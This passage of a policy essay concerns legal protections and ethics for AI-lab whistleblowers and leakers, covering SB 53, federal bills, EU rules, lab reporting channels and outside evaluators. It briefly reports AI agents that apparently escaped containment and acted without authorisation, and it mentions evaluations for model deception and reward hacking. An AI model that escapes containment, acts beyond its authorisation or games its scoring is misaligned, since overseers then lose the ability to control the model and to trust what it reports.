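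Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that these words would require an employee to show both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly, and would let the company cite almost any response as a defence. This worry is reasonable, because labs seldom do nothing about a bad test result, but it is slightly overstated, because the bill also protects people who reasonably but wrongly believe that the company's conduct met the definition.

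They also want the bill to mention equity, since courts have not settled whether unvested shares count as lost pay. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. At those figures, doubling the cash half would roughly replace a year's total pay. The heavy losses would fall on people whose shares had risen a lot since the company granted them, often the senior staff who know most.

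The Senate sent the bill to the committee that handles labour law, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. Twenty-two groups have written in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. If Congress doesn't pass Grassley's own bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

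A broader proposal could weaken protection for some lab staff in California. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would protect only people who report a violation of federal AI law. For three years, it would also override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. If a court decided that SB 53's whistleblower section was such a law, staff would lose its protection for warning about dangerous but legal conduct. They would still be protected if they reported a lab for breaking its own safety framework, because the draft would make frameworks binding under federal law.

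In October 2026 three House members introduced a narrower bill to protect people who report wrongdoing within the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The bill might help an employee who reports that their lab advertised a model as safer than it was.

### Investors and trade secrets

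A company that hides a danger from its investors may be committing fraud, and an employee can report that to the SEC, as Frances Haugen did with Facebook. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report to the SEC and offers some of them a share of the resulting penalties. Gitau and colleagues note that a contract can violate SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding such reports, even if it never stopped anyone from reporting.

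The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a superior, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's staff therefore have more protection now that its shares trade publicly. But securities law is little help if the company has told investors about the danger an employee wants to report, or if that danger is too small to affect the share price.

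People who report to an agency may also have to reveal trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. California's general whistleblower law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, has an exception for trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so it probably gives better protection to a covered employee who gives the attorney general a confidential test result.

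### Europe

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and their staff, shareholders, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. They may report inside the company or go directly to an authority. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law, but a breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it.

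The need to point to a violation is less of an obstacle in the EU than in America. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who learns that a lab ignored a bad test result can often reasonably suspect a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice on how to meet these duties, according to a guide for lab staff by METR (2026).

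The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people submit reports and answer the office's questions anonymously. Someone in California can use the tool too, but the EU's whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for them if their lab dismissed them.

### Whether the law protects a call to a reporter

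The EU directive protects people who go public, but only under certain conditions. They qualify if they have reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. They can also go straight to the press if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

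American law gives lab employees no comparable right. SB 53, Grassley's bill and Sarbanes-Oxley all leave journalists out of the list of people to whom an employee may safely report. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper. Federal labour law does let most employees who aren't managers discuss their pay and working conditions with reporters, but a model's safety test results would not normally count as either.

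US law protects federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, even to a journalist, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is officially secret. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from certain long flights to save money. The government dismissed him, but the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015. Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the United States to let employees take a disclosure directly to the public, which is true of most private companies but not of the federal government.

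Gitau and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Their version would protect people who go public after other channels have failed, or who reasonably believe that those channels are futile or that the danger is serious and imminent. It would exclude classified information. Their proposal is close to both the EU's conditions and the fourth promise in the Right to Warn letter.

### The labs' own channels

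The campaign group Future of Life Institute compared the labs' whistleblowing policies in November 2025. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored individual measures up to 10 and gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three had similar averages for different reasons. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible but 3 for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic scored 0 for accessibility and 10 for the range of people protected. According to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had described its policy in a survey response but had not published it, so readers had to trust that description. Anthropic said it planned to share more soon.

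Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team. The lawyers who receive a complaint might later have to defend the company against the person who made it, so an employee could reasonably hesitate to use these channels even if the written policy is good.

Nobody outside the labs knows how often staff use these channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group, compared six labs in *AI Companies* and found that none published outcomes. When the group campaigned for labs to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

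*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal from that campaign, says that three-quarters of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had first raised the problem inside their organisations. Their reports succeeded, so the figure may not be typical, but it suggests that many whistleblowers give their employer a chance to fix the problem first.

Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on reports from covered employees. The figures won't include complaints that stay inside a lab. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff saw few dangers or that they didn't trust the attorney general to act.

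### Outside auditors

Some AI labs have agreed with the White House to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

Auditors could make some leaks unnecessary if they see the failed tests and can tell someone outside the company. But an employee who reports a concern to a private auditor is poorly protected, because SB 53 only covers reports to officials and to certain people inside the lab. For the same reason, the law would not clearly have protected OpenAI's staff in the dispute over their contact with METR.

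Staff at independent evaluators may lack protection too. Gitau and colleagues point out that they often test a model under an unpaid partnership, so they are neither the lab's employees nor its contractors. Grassley's bill might not cover them if they reported that a lab had published only its favourable results.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require the largest labs to undergo outside audits. The government would license the auditors, who would report to a federal agency and could refer violations to prosecutors. Labs would have to give the auditors enough access. In July 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

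### An engineer and a failed test

Suppose an engineer at a large lab in San Francisco tests whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon and finds that it would. Managers add a filter and release the model a week later without repeating the test. The engineer thinks users can easily bypass the filter. The lab has broken no law, because its published framework leaves release decisions to management and it has said nothing false about the model.

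If the lab had promised in its framework to repeat failed tests, she could report a violation. Because it didn't, her protection depends on whether she counts as a covered employee and how much harm she can reasonably expect.

| Who she could tell | Whether the law would protect her | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or the anonymous internal channel | Yes, if she is a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk | Withdraw the model or improve the filter |
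| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, on the same conditions | Pass on the report, but perhaps little else if the lab broke no law |
| The SEC | Only if she reasonably believes the lab misled investors | Penalise the lab for misleading investors |
| The EU's AI Office | Probably not against dismissal in California | Investigate, and order changes if the lab broke the AI Act |
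| An outside evaluator or auditor | Not clearly | Repeat the test and press the lab to act |
| A reporter | No | Publish the story |

The internal channel is an obvious place to start because managers can act the same day, but these managers have already seen the result and released the model anyway. The directors might overrule them, but SB 53 only requires the lab to show directors complaints once a quarter, and by then the public could have been using the model for months.

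The attorney general might not be able to help either. LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over risks like this. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to tell her what happened to her report. It also exempts the report from public records law, so other people might never learn about the failed test.

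A lab employee who wants to disclose a test result might call a reporter, who would promise not to name her, could publish within days and doesn't need to show that the lab broke a law. But if only eight people saw the result, the lab could fairly easily work out from the article who she was. It could also identify her if she used the anonymous internal channel, since SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a lab from looking for the person who complained. The difference is that she could sue if the lab dismissed her for using the internal channel.

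Her options would be worse if the model had failed a test of how it talks to suicidal users. The danger would probably fall outside SB 53's definition, so even a report to the attorney general might not protect her unless she reasonably suspected a violation of another law. In New York she could still report it as a substantial and specific danger.

She could also go to the attorney general first and call a reporter only if nothing changed within three months. In an EU country, this could protect her if she reasonably believed that the lab had breached the AI Act. In California, the lab could still dismiss her for the call if it could prove that it would have done so even had she not gone to the attorney general.

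## Whether leaks count as oversight, and how to plan for them

American law gives lab employees no general protection for talking to reporters, but doing so may still benefit the public. People who defend leaks as informal oversight claim that insiders know of dangers outsiders can't see, that official overseers lack information or independence, that publicity changes how organisations behave, and that leaks do more good than harm.

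The law professor Benkler (2014) gives one of the fullest versions of this argument in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*. He wrote the paper after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programmes, and he limits the argument to "accountability leaks", which reveal serious lawbreaking, error or incompetence. He thinks ordinary leaks do little for accountability. Large organisations go wrong, he argues, because colleagues reinforce one another's beliefs, subordinates keep bad news from their bosses and internal reviewers share the same blind spots. An employee's conscience is largely independent of these failures, so he or she may object even when every reviewer is satisfied.

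### Whether the argument works

Insiders know things that outsiders need to hear. In a letter to Altman, Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". He asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

But outsiders can find a lot without a leak. Blumenthal also described how researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers could do this only because the agents had used a public site, and they suspected that OpenAI had known about it since June. If they were right, an employee could have told the public months earlier. Research on corporate fraud is similarly mixed. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi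 Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had brought only roughly one in six to light, though that was more than auditors or the SEC had.

Benkler's best evidence that official overseers can fail comes from the surveillance programmes. Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, knew how the government was interpreting the law and thought the public would be shocked, but secrecy rules let them give only vague warnings. A judge on the secret surveillance court wrote that a key privacy safeguard had "never functioned effectively". Congress did nothing for years, but its members introduced 19 reform bills within six months of Snowden's disclosures. A Senate inquiry found at most one case in which the collection of phone records had mattered, a transfer of $8,500 to a Somali militant group, although intelligence chiefs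 had credited it with foiling 54 terrorist plots.

One response is to strengthen the overseers. A leaker overrules everyone with the authority to decide whether a secret should be kept, and may know less than they do. This is a good reason to prefer official channels when they work, but overseers may not know what they are missing. Blumenthal cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had given outside investigators data on only one week of its agents' activity. He also asked when the company had told its own safety committee about the breaches. Without that report, he might not have known to ask about the missing weeks.

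Publicity doesn't always change much. Platformer describes a pattern in which members of a safety team speak out, and the company then dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Critics who give their names can at least attract politicians' attention, though testifying at a hearing doesn't by itself change what any lab does. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, warned publicly that AI might escape human control. American lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify while the council considered a package of AI bills.

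Benkler's stronger point is that fear of a leak can restrain people before anything leaks. The experts President Obama asked to review surveillance used the name "Front Page Rule" for the principle that officials shouldn't do in secret what they couldn't defend if a newspaper revealed it. Nobody can count the bad decisions this fear prevents, and it may also teach people to hide their decisions better. Benkler observes that the rule only discourages what would cause a scandal, so a lab might follow it and still do something dangerous that is too technical to interest most readers.

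The claim that leaks do more good than harm is the hardest to establish. Sagar points out that the harm from a leak often stays secret. He says that Chelsea Manning's disclosures led to the loss of some sources of information, and that Snowden's may have helped China hide its plans for the South China Sea. Benkler replies that only one leak to the American press has created the classic wartime risk of alerting an enemy. In 1942 a naval officer, Morton Seligman, leaked decoded Japanese dispatches, and their publication could have revealed that the United States had broken Japan's naval codes.

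But Benkler can count only the harms that became public, so he doesn't fully answer Sagar. A leak about an AI model could also do a different kind of harm by revealing how to misuse it. The argument for leaks as oversight therefore justifies some disclosures of serious danger, especially when official channels have failed, but not leaking in general.

### Whether the public needs to know the source

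In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar argues that people who reveal official secrets should ideally do so openly, so that readers can judge whether they are serving the public or a faction. Few will accept the likely punishment, so most stay anonymous. Readers then can't judge their motives, and officials can use the same anonymity to manipulate the public. But Congress and the courts depend on the executive branch for information, so Sagar concludes that the public has to tolerate anonymous leaks while treating them sceptically. A lab's directors and regulators similarly depend on its managers for information.

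In his reply to Pozen, Sagar suggests judging disclosures case by case. In his view, people should celebrate a leak that reveals serious moral or legal wrongdoing, but may criticise or even punish someone who gives away secrets without exposing such wrongdoing.

Benkler cares much less about motive. He wants Congress to create a defence for people whom prosecutors charge over a leak, and for journalists who help to publish it. The defendant would have to show three things:

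- They reasonably believed that they were exposing a substantial violation of law, or systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance.
- They took reasonable steps to limit the harm.
- They used a channel likely to inform the public.

The government would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and that it outweighed the expected benefit. It couldn't count harm that came from people learning about the wrongdoing itself, because otherwise the most shocking conduct would be the hardest to expose. Benkler would also give little weight to general complaints that a leak makes officials less candid.

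The case of Samuel Morison shows that a sincere motive would not be enough for the defence to succeed. Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave a military magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction, and said he wanted Americans to support more military spending. Even if he was sincere, the defence would fail because the photographs revealed no American wrongdoing.

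Congress has not adopted Benkler's proposal, which covers only criminal charges. A lab employee is more likely to face dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. Courts could ask similar questions in those cases, but that would extend the proposal beyond what he discussed.

The philosopher Eric Boot argues that a legal system contradicts itself if it forbids certain disclosures and also grants a right to make them. A defence avoids this problem because the prohibition stays in place and a court decides afterwards whether to excuse the person who broke it. Benkler bases his defence on the public's need for the information, so it doesn't apply when publication would do the public more harm than good. A defence based on the leaker's freedom of expression would protect trivial leaks as well as important ones.

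In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Candice Delmas describes the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets as political vigilantism, because a private person takes over a decision that belongs to the state. She thinks it can still be justified if the leaker acts with restraint and the public ought to have the information. Her worry applies less to leaks from a lab, since nobody elected its managers to decide what the public should know about dangerous models.

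In the early 1980s, Richard De George argued that an employee may go public about a company's product if it threatens serious harm and she has told her superior and exhausted the company's internal channels, up to the board. He thought she had a duty to go public only if she also had documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that publicity would work. These conditions are sensible for a car with a slowly emerging defect, but too demanding for someone who expects her employer to release a dangerous model next week.

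### A test for a leak

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a leak from a lab. The list is inferred from the work of Sagar, Benkler and De George, none of whom proposed it for AI labs.

- **Seriousness:** Does the leak expose a grave danger, lawbreaking or deception?
- **Evidence:** Would it convince someone with no stake in the dispute?
- **Proportion:** Did the source reveal only what the public needed, and limit the harm?
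- **Other routes:** Did the source try official channels, or have good reason to think they would fail or take too long?
- **Accountability:** Can somebody question the source and hold them responsible for what they said?

A source who gives their name publicly is the most accountable. An anonymous source can still be partly accountable if an editor knows who they are and can question them further. These answers are matters of degree, and a strong answer on seriousness can make up for a weaker one elsewhere. Benkler similarly treats the importance of the wrongdoing as the main factor.

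Two hard cases show where the questions conflict. One is Mark Felt, whose Watergate disclosures were true but who probably also wanted to run the FBI. The other is the imaginary engineer whose lab released a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In this case, her managers ignore her warning, and she gives a newspaper the complete test record under her own name.

| Question | Felt | The engineer |
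|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | The White House was obstructing a criminal investigation | Many people might die |
| Evidence | He had read the FBI's files, and reporters checked his claims elsewhere | The full record of the test |
| Proportion | He mostly confirmed or corrected what reporters had found | The record includes the questions that produced dangerous answers |
| Other routes | His director was passing FBI files to the White House | She told her managers but no public authority |
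| Accountability | Woodward knew who he was; the public didn't until 2005 | She gave her name |

Felt does well on the first three questions and reasonably well on the fourth. His ambition doesn't change that, but it suggests what he might have left out. In the same period, he was authorising the illegal searches for which a jury later convicted him, and he had good reason not to mention them to Woodward. A reporter with an ambitious source should therefore spend less time judging the source's character and more time looking into what the source would rather not discuss.

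The engineer is more admirable than Felt, but her leak is worse because, if the newspaper prints the record, readers will learn how to get the same help from the model. Benkler suggests limiting harm by removing the dangerous details, waiting until they are no longer dangerous, or choosing an outlet that can handle sensitive documents. But a newspaper that knows how to edit diplomatic cables may not know which line of a biology protocol to remove.

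Removing the details also weakens the evidence, because the lab can deny the finding and readers can't check it. An outside evaluator with the right expertise could read the full record and tell the newspaper whether the finding holds up. If the engineer can't arrange that, she should take the record to a public authority, even though it may act slowly or not at all.

### What boards can do

The following three proposals for boards are inferences from what went wrong at OpenAI and Hewlett-Packard, and nobody seems to have tested them at an AI lab.

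Directors should write their explanation before they vote to remove a chief executive. It should fit on a page and include two or three examples they witnessed themselves, to avoid exposing a frightened employee. A lawyer should clear it before the vote, and the directors should decide who will answer questions from staff and investors that day. OpenAI's board had usable examples in 2023 but published none until Altman had returned.

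A leak of the draft could warn the chief executive, and a public accusation could bring a lawsuit. An early explanation may also turn out to be incomplete. In November 2019 McDonald's announced that it had dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a consensual relationship with an employee. The next year it sued him, alleging that he had hidden relationships with three other employees, and he eventually returned more than $105 million. The company had to correct its explanation publicly, but its staff had been told from the start why he was dismissed. OpenAI's directors would have had a harder task, because Altman disputed their account and employees expected to lose money without him.

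A board also needs a record that would hold up if it became public. For each complaint, the directors should note who saw the event, which documents support it, what the accused person or other witnesses say, and which claims nobody has checked. Sutskever's memo attributed claims to people he hadn't asked. If the directors had called one or two of those people, they could have dropped the weakest claims or made them much harder to dispute.

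Each call would have increased the risk that Altman found out, though. Fear of disclosure can also make notes less frank. Hospitals face this problem in morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss deaths and mistakes. Many American states keep such reviews out of malpractice lawsuits so that doctors will speak openly. A lab can't give its own records that protection, as the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit showed. Benkler cites the hospital conferences, and reviews of near misses on aircraft carriers, as ways for closed organisations to imitate outside criticism, but he doubts that they ever fully escape the group's shared assumptions.

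When something leaks, one team should investigate whether the claims are true and another should look for the source. The first team should report to independent directors and should not share its interview notes with the second. Otherwise employees who can confirm the problem will worry about becoming suspects. If someone may be stealing model weights, the search for the source must start immediately, but a separate team can still run it.

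In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised an executive he had hired. British regulators fined him about £642,000, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. The letter had gone to the bank rather than a newspaper, but Staley had the same conflict of interest as an executive who runs an inquiry into a leak that embarrassed him. British banks must now appoint a director as a "whistleblowers' champion" to oversee how they treat such reports.

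Two teams cost more than one and may interview the same people twice. In a very small company, or when only three people knew the secret, keeping the inquiries apart may be impossible. The team checking the substance may also need to know who the source is to judge whether that person could have seen what they described.

### What labs can do

A lab could publish all its safety findings on fixed dates, including failed tests and near misses. This proposal is another inference. Leaking a result would achieve less if the lab were going to publish it in a month anyway, and outsiders would notice a missing report. A schedule would also make it harder to release only flattering research. According to Windows Central, anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's negative effects on the economy.

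*Leaking and Legitimacy* (Kwoka, 2015) gives some reason to think that openness can protect secrets. Kwoka draws on research showing that people are more likely to obey rules when they think the authorities apply them fairly. She argues that unfair procedures for getting government information helped to motivate Manning and Snowden, who leaked more documents than they could have read in full. Better transparency laws might therefore prevent some of the most indiscriminate leaks. But her main evidence is what a few famous people said and did, so a lab can't use it to estimate how many leaks a fairer system would prevent.

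Medicine shows why a deadline isn't enough. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials they checked had met the deadline. The researchers could count the missing results because sponsors have to register trials in advance. A lab should likewise announce its planned tests before it knows the results. Competitors would learn something about its plans, though, and managers might avoid tests that could embarrass them.

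Labs should also tell employees exactly what they may discuss with outside evaluators. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do this "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would begin working with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site. They will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, and will publish their conclusions.

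The pilot gives evaluators less access to staff than Altman promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That makes them of little use to an employee worried about a manager.

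OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

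A clearer policy might list subjects that any employee can discuss with an approved evaluator without asking, and a shorter list of forbidden ones, such as customer data and model weights. Someone would rule on doubtful cases within a day, and managers wouldn't learn who had spoken. These details go beyond what Korbak and colleagues requested. The policy would put trade secrets at greater risk, because employees will sometimes misjudge what is safe to share.

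Nuclear power provides a precedent for much wider access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and operators must give them "unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The inspectors work for the government, so an operator can't end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings. Even with this access, inspectors can miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a large hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor vessel. The resident inspectors had missed it.

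Labs and evaluators need to agree on when findings become public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but without a limit it would let a lab delay bad news indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In 2019 it reported that companies had fixed about 96% of the flaws before its deadline. That practice suggests a similar limit for AI evaluations. Some faults in a model may take longer to fix, so evaluators might need to publish a warning first and the technical details later.

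### What regulators and newsrooms can do

A regulator should treat a leak as a reason to ask for records, not as proof. Blumenthal did something like this when he responded to the anonymous remark in *Time* by asking OpenAI for a list of incidents. A complete list would confirm or refute the remark without anyone identifying the employee. But one senator's letter doesn't compel an answer, so a body with the power to demand documents could follow up better. That body should publish what it finds even if the leak was wrong. But competitors and disgruntled employees could use this process to tie up a lab and its regulator with bad tips.

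Regulators also need to know what a source stands to gain, but they shouldn't dismiss a warning because of it. Harry Markopolos repeatedly told the SEC that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. Some officials were less inclined to believe him because he had worked for a competitor and they thought he was after a reward. His analysis was largely mathematical, and they could have tested it whatever they thought of him. Madoff's scheme collapsed in 2008, more than eight years after the first warning.

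Newsrooms already try to corroborate anonymous claims. They could also tell readers whether each claim rests on a document, several people with separate knowledge, or one person. This suggestion is an inference from coverage of OpenAI in 2023, when readers of several articles could easily have mistaken one circle of sources for several. More checking takes time, and a competitor may publish first. In 2016, after two front-page errors, the *New York Times* began requiring a top editor's approval for any story whose main point relied entirely on anonymous sources. That rule makes a top editor responsible for the decision, but it doesn't ensure that the sources are independent of one another.

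Reporters should also describe a source's interest when they can do so without identifying the person. Readers learn more from "an investor who wants Altman to return" than from "a person familiar with the matter". At a small lab, even that description could expose the source, and some people will refuse to talk if their interest will be described.

Disclosing an interest can also backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in 2005 in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing didn't allow for it enough. So a newspaper that describes a source's interest still has to check the source's claims, because readers probably won't discount them enough.
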